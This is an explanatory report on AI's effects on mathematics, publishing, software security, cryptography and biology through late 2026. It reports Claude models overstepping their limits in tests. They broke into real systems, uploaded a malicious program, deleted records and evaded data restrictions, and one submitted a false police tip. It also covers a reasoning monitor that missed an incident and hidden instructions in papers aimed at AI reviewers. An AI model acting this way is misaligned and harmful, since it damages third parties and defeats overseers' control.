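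However, the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. If somebody had defined the zeta function wrongly, a valid proof could establish something trivial. People therefore have to read the theorem's statement, but not its proof. In this case the statement is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.

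The day after the release, Lean's community certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: the statement was right; dozens of people had compiled the code without errors; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement; and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

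Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo in Canada. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel verified the proof, rather than Claude. Rubinstein also published the scripts so others could repeat the check.

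A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo became public within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that they were still working through it on 24 November. The delay was partly because the draft was incomplete, but Alpöge's proof, which would fill more than 250,000 pages, took only a day to check.

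Understanding the proof will take longer. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the hypothesis was true, and mathematicians could rely on those conclusions at once. But they also hoped that a proof would contain new ideas for other problems, and Williams thought this one was too long and rough to judge. By 22 November Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI tools. It reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which the guide itself fully proves. Three days later a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length, which should make the ideas easier to find.

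### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematicians found it harder to judge an earlier release, the 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these problems had full solutions and another 27 per cent had solutions to special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that computation cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

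Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Specialists would have to read the arguments for results without a complete Lean proof, and several hundred of these results arrived on one day.

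*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to December, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mentions measure attention, which is only a rough guide to importance, but a change this large doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, were also a minority of the results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

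The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to this way of doing mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply that argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They argue that because human attention is limited, a flood of unreadable proofs makes the valuable ones harder to find.

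This argument is now much weaker as a point about truth, since nobody needs to read 17 million lines to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It still holds as a point about mathematicians' attention, particularly for results without a formal proof. A mathematician can lose a month to a manuscript that turns out to be wrong, while the company that produced it may have lost a few hundred dollars.

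In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) is more welcoming but shares part of the concern. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow if people understood the new ideas in them, and gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He also criticised the Association for Human Mathematics for complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". His criticism seems fair, since mathematicians have never needed permission to solve an open problem.

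Models can also make human work easier to check. Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic, it wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. A community project with the same aim had been under way since 2024. If translating proofs into Lean becomes cheap, journals could ask for a formal proof with every mathematics paper. Most other research can't be checked this way, because no program can confirm that a laboratory measured its blood samples properly. Even the recent AI discoveries in biology need experiments to confirm them.

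### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the site's figures for three Septembers: 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

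On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anybody could write papers, so moderators could deal individually with the few people who greatly exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. The new rule is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators were also seeing more papers with little content. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that arXiv also complained of "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several papers.

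Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to read them too. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large groups to get round it by taking turns to submit.

Submissions rose 4.4 per cent from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years takes growth of about 3 per cent a month, so there was no sign of a slowdown, although a single month is little to go on. The limit on each author's submissions will hardly affect the total if most of the growth comes from people who post only occasionally.

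Avasthi (2026), who drafted a critical blog post with Claude's help, objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time moderators have. A laboratory that really does get results faster with AI has to wait like everyone else. This delay is a drawback, but without some limit its papers would sit in a longer queue with many worse ones. A limit that rose with an author's record might be fairer to productive researchers, though it would favour established ones over newcomers.

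The figures don't show how much of the growth AI caused. Submissions to the site's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, but many more people now work in the field. A study that follows individual authors is better evidence.

### More papers and a weaker signal

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed about two million papers posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv and two similar sites, one for biology and one mainly for social science. One of the researchers, Paul Ginsparg, founded arXiv. They used an algorithm to estimate from the wording which abstracts a language model had helped to write. They treated each author's first paper flagged this way as the start of that author's AI use, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign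 of using AI.

Authors who started using AI then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on the other two sites. AI may not explain all of the difference, because people with several papers to finish have more reason to try a writing tool. The algorithm also made mistakes, and the data stop before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

The study also found that, among papers apparently written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference, while the opposite was true of papers written with AI. Complex prose had been a useful, if imperfect, sign of a good paper, but AI made it misleading. Reviewers may also have recognised the style of a language model and marked the papers down, which would produce the same pattern even if the research was no worse.

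Good writing used to be a useful signal because it took effort, and authors who were careful with their sentences were often careful with their data as well. A reviewer who has a few hours for a paper can't repeat the experiment, so such signs matter. Suppose that a share q of submitted papers report careful research, and that a share s of the careful papers and a share r of the careless ones are well written. Then

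share of well-written papers that are careful = qs ÷ [qs + (1 − q)r]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all papers are careful, and that 80 per cent of the careful papers are well written but only 20 per cent of the careless ones are. A well-written paper then has an 80 per cent chance of being careful. Once AI makes every paper well written, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and reviewers can no longer use the prose to judge how careful a paper is. If easier writing also doubles the number of careless papers, the chance falls to one in three. The two effects are worse together because reviewers have more to read just as they lose a quick way to decide which papers deserve their time.

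Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) studied one kind of careless paper in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, published in *PLOS Biology*. Each paper used NHANES, a freely downloadable American government survey that combines interviews with medical examinations, to link a single factor, such as a substance in the blood, to a single illness. The researchers found 341 such papers from the previous decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

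NHANES records so many factors and illnesses that a program can test thousands of pairs for a link. By the usual standard of significance, about one in 20 unrelated pairs will seem related, so testing 1,000 of them would yield about 50 false discoveries. Each can become a paper that looks sound on its own. Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they run many tests. When Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to a group of papers on depression, about half of the reported links were no longer significant.

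The study doesn't prove that language models wrote these papers. The increase began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and businesses that sell ready-made papers to researchers existed long before. Software that automatically downloads and analyses the data may have contributed to the increase as much as software that writes the text. But a language model can do both, and can reword one template to make hundreds of similar papers look different to an editor or a plagiarism checker.

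### References that don't exist

Invented references are among the easiest errors to check, since a search will usually show whether the work exists. Language models produce them because references have a very predictable form. A model can fill in names, a year, a title and a journal that are typical of the subject, but only one combination is right, and many papers appear too rarely in the training text for the model to have learned it.

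Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that has only been pre-trained will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of people's birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Greater scale doesn't remove this problem, because no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, or a little-known paper to its page numbers.

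For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-4o on literature reviews about mental health. It invented 35 of 176 references, or 20 per cent, and 45 per cent of the real ones contained errors such as a wrong date. It invented 6 per cent of the references on depression but 28 and 29 per cent of those on two less studied disorders, which fits the explanation that models invent more references on topics with less training data.

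GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, but these tests don't show further progress with GPT-4o, partly because the subjects were different. Later models probably do better in ordinary use. Many can search the web and copy a reference from the page, and some decline to answer more often when they are unsure, so the rates above should not be applied to the models of late 2026. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer invented references overall. If the rate halves while people have models write four times as many references, the number of invented ones doubles.

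Some invented references have reached published papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, reported finding 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences, even though several reviewers had read each paper. About 1 per cent of the papers were affected, and a far smaller share of the references, since a typical paper has dozens. The conference's organisers replied that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate the research. That is true, but if nobody looked up a reference, other parts of the paper may also have gone unchecked.

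Courts have been stricter. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. A search of a legal database would have exposed the mistake in minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Help with English and with checking

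Judging a paper's care by its prose was also unfair, because reviewers could underrate excellent research by non-native speakers who wrote awkward English. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. Non-native speakers reported rejections because of their writing about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did.

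Kusumegi and colleagues found especially large increases in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, of 43 to 89 per cent depending on the preprint site. Many of these papers may describe sound work that would otherwise have taken much longer to write up in English, or never been written up at all. A rule against AI writing would affect these researchers most, and detectors have wrongly flagged essays by foreign students in the past. Requiring authors to share their data and analysis would be fairer because it tests the research rather than the English, but somebody would still have to check the shared material.

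Models can do some of that work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. The average number of mistakes that the checker found in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, and longer papers would contain more of them even if authors were just as careful. All these papers had passed human review, so such a checker would help reviewers who have time to confirm the mistakes it flags.

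Letting a model decide whether to accept a paper would be riskier, because authors can tailor their papers to it. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Such tricks are less likely to work when a model checks a formula or looks up a reference, because ordinary software or a person can confirm the answer.

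## Claude: software security, biology and actions nobody asked for

A model that can run programs and use websites can do damage before anyone has read what it wrote. Claude gained these abilities in about two years. When Anthropic released it as a chat assistant in March 2023, it could write a short program, but a person had to copy the code, run it and report any error messages. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) tested language models on 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could solve 72.5 per cent of a checked subset of 500 problems. The newer model could also run code as it worked, so only part of the improvement came from the model itself.

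A model that uses tools in this way over many steps is called an agent. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt so the model can choose its next command. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ

If a single mistake meant failure, an agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it would finish 90 per cent. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, but the calculation helps to explain why a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible. In some of Anthropic's security tests, Claude worked on a single exercise for up to 34 hours.

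### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private files. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It attributed Mythos Preview's ability to its general coding skill, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its flaws.

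Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic also reported that the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

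Developers did not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity. When The Next Web reported on the scan in May, reviewers had confirmed that 1,094 were that serious, and developers had repaired only 97. For each flaw, somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Every user then has to install the repair. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now receive reports faster than they can read them.

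Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck considers tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws, but it found many discrepancies in the ledger, which after five months still covered only a small fraction of the claimed findings. The ledger is therefore good evidence that the backlog is large, but it does not reliably measure the exact size.

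The surge extends well beyond Anthropic. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that share held steady while the total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400.

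Faster discovery of software flaws may help developers more than attackers in the long run, because a proper repair removes a flaw for good and developers can scan new software before they release it. The immediate danger is that a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Companies that update within hours gain the most, while a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may be worse off for a while.

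### Criminals and spies

Anthropic publishes reports on people it has caught misusing Claude. The table shows four of the most serious cases.

| Date of report | Who used Claude | Purpose | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A criminal | Stealing data from at least 17 organisations and demanding money | Nearly every stage, including setting the ransoms |
| November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Spying on about 30 organisations | 80 to 90 per cent of the work |
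| September 2026 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Spying on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Most routine work |
| September 2026 | Criminals apparently linked to the group ShinyHunters | Stealing customer data and demanding money | Nearly all the work in one theft |

In the extortion case of August 2025, the criminal let Claude decide which data to steal and how to word the threats. Claude also examined the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much they could pay, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic's report (2025) also includes less ambitious schemes, such as a chatbot for romance scams and a shop for stolen payment cards.

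Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers the Chinese operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. In 2020, OpenAI had expected this kind of unreliability to hold back propagandists. It slowed the spies down, but the model was still useful to them. Some security researchers complained that the report contained no technical evidence outsiders could use to check it.

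Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a Russian group had automated so much that its members mainly adjusted the procedures that Claude followed. When security software began to recognise the group's malicious programs, AI agents altered them until they were no longer detected. Detection used to force attackers to spend time and money, and this automation removes some of that benefit. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

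In one of the ShinyHunters cases, a criminal obtained login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another, a criminal claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting. Companies offer such rewards to encourage honest researchers, whose work can look much like a criminal's until the report or the theft.

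Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals much about who is behind it. Lone criminals could now run campaigns that had required a skilled team a year earlier. CyberScoop notes that the cases also include a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed tools for exploiting software flaws. Other people used Claude for fake dating apps, weapons software, and identifying and monitoring dissidents. The cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

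The conclusion about lone criminals is plausible, but Anthropic had no comparison group. ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before it had these tools, and nobody knows how many of the recent ones would have happened without them. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to write malicious software or other tools for attacks. This sample is larger, but it still includes only people who were caught.

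Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the September report, which mostly means that it closed accounts, improved its safeguards and shared information with the authorities and other companies. These steps came too late for many victims, who had already lost their data. In one case, criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate business.

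Only one of the reported cases of misuse, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities, concerned Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards for their absence from the cyber cases. That may be right, but Fable had been on general sale for less than three months when the period ended, and more skilful users may also be harder to catch. Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical. Like OpenAI's reports on influence operations, its reports cover only what the company detected and chose to publish, so a rise in the number of cases could reflect more customers or better detection.

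### HAWK and the weaknesses of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a flaw in the mathematics underlying HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures. Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in how people wrote or set up a program. Mathematical flaws are rarer and potentially much worse, because they affect every program that follows the same design.

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. The website's owner signs with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with a matching public key. To forge one, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that should take far too long. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's signatures, so in 2022 the American standards agency, NIST, asked for new schemes. HAWK, one of the schemes submitted, came from an international team that included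 researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation to find, develop and test the attack. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised it on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the central idea as impractical, but another found a way to use it.

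HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but not whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one. The attack roughly halves the strength of a key, which cryptographers measure in bits. Breaking a key with a strength of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root:

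2^(n/2) = √(2^n)

The expected work to break a small version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a 67-millionfold reduction. The HAWK team had published this version as a challenge for attackers, not for real use, and larger keys remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Its designers withdrew HAWK the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

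A cryptography researcher's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that Claude applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had, and that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes the result less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for security, because many other schemes have also received less attention than they deserve. Anyone could check the attack by running the code against the challenge version and seeing it recover the key within hours.

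Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to improve an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. The attack remains far too slow to carry out and does not affect the full version. At first the model kept answering that there was nothing to find, and it made progress only after a researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for something new and difficult. A tester who had stopped at the first answer would have badly underestimated the model's ability. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

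The attack on HAWK is a clear example of dual use because the same discovery could have harmed security if someone else had made it. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack before anybody relied on the scheme. The $100,000 cost would not deter a spy agency, and if one had found the attack first and said nothing, governments and companies might have adopted HAWK without knowing about the weakness.

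On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, and they told the American government before publishing it. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

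Secrecy gives people time to replace a method that millions of devices use, but it also means that most outsiders have to take the companies' word for how serious the problem is. Britain's cybersecurity agency did confirm that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses at about the same time, which supports her argument because it suggests that a third group may soon find some too.

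### Help for novices in biology

The main fear in biology is that a model could help someone without training to make a dangerous pathogen. A model's score on a biology exam can't settle this, because the person could also use textbooks and search engines. Researchers therefore assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare the results. The improvement is called uplift:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

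An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio depends on the task as well as the model. If people already score 80 per cent without a model, even a perfect score with one gives an uplift of only 1.25.

Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 (Anthropic, 2025). With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, the average was 42 per cent, an uplift of 1.7.

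Anthropic added stricter protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out the need for them as clearly as it had for earlier models. It had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Some protections make the model harder to steal. Others limit its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected these to cause refusals on only a very narrow set of topics.

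The trial had small groups, and it measured the quality of a written plan. A sensible plan may still fail in the laboratory, because carrying it out takes practical skill, materials and time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested practical skill by having 153 novices attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main series, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The people with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

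This is the best evidence that knowledge from a chatbot doesn't easily turn into laboratory skill. However, only nine people completed the series, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at working out why an experiment failed.

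Results are quite different for biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. These problems leave out laboratory work, but some steps in biological research take place at a computer, and a person with laboratory training might need help only with those.

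Trials cannot include a determined attacker with a year to spare, and they cannot ethically test the task that matters most. Existing results suggest that models already give novices substantial help with knowledge and planning, but their effect on practical work remains uncertain. There is also some evidence that malicious users are interested. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes biological misuse, and WDBO reports that somebody asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The request is alarming, but it does not show that the person could have done the work.

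Precaution makes more sense in biology than in most other areas, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. But much of the knowledge that would help someone make a virus more dangerous also helps researchers develop vaccines, so a filter that checks only the question may block researchers as well as attackers.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

Agents can also cause harm that the person who gave them the task didn't want. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It later found a fourth, from January. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had given it access.

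In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious program to a public website from which developers install software. Fifteen systems installed the program, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

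Anthropic first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but revised that account in September. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. This hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

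The three incidents disclosed in July came from six of the roughly 141,000 test runs Anthropic searched, or about one run in 23,500. The rate was low mainly because the circumstances were unusual, and most runs probably never presented the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Agents will meet more unusual circumstances as people use them for more things.

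Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 30 per cent of the recreated tests. They did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time. Recklessness therefore does not have to increase with each new model, but greater ability increases the damage a reckless model can do. An older model could not have registered an account, published a working program and used the results without help.

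Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that looks for dangerous intentions in a model's written reasoning. It would have caught the other incidents the company studied closely, but it would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had temporarily paused some training and security tests. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation.

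### The false police tip

A model can cause trouble without exceptional ability. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in and submitted a police tip form.

Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police began "I may have information regarding this case" and described having seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden forms in general. A person would probably have known without a rule that inventing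 a witness to a murder was wrong.

The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened and another nine to tell the police, according to the dates in most accounts. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that the company notified them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

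Anthropic published the case on 9 October with several others. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and evading the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with statistics and got data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

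Anthropic explains most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Persistence also makes an agent useful, because a programmer does not want one that gives up at the first error message. Developers have to teach a model to distinguish faults it should overcome from limits it should respect, though an error message and a refused request can look alike. The Philadelphia tip does not fit this explanation, because the model faced no obstacle. The police received a false statement, though Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example text and was not trying to mislead anyone.

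Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked every case it had described, but the tool may miss new ones. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent checks. Cutting off internet access protects the public from Anthropic's own tests, but customers' agents still need the web for ordinary work, which includes submitting forms that people mostly want them to submit.

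## Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model with two sets of safeguards

A company can cut its own tests off from the internet, but once it sells a model, it has to prevent harm while people use that model for ordinary work. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Mythos has the more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The release is therefore a good test of whether safeguards can keep up with a model's abilities.

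### What each product allows

Organisations can apply for Mythos through one programme for security teams or another for life sciences researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two products on a test of scientific work at a computer. Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. So the safeguards reduce performance very little in most scientific work, at least of the kind tested.

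For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic published only Mythos's scores. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent, up from 78.3 for the previous version. Fable has the same ability, but its safeguards normally block its use. Those safeguards depend largely on programs that run alongside the model, so anyone who stole the model's parameters, or found a reliable way round those programs, would have something close to Mythos.

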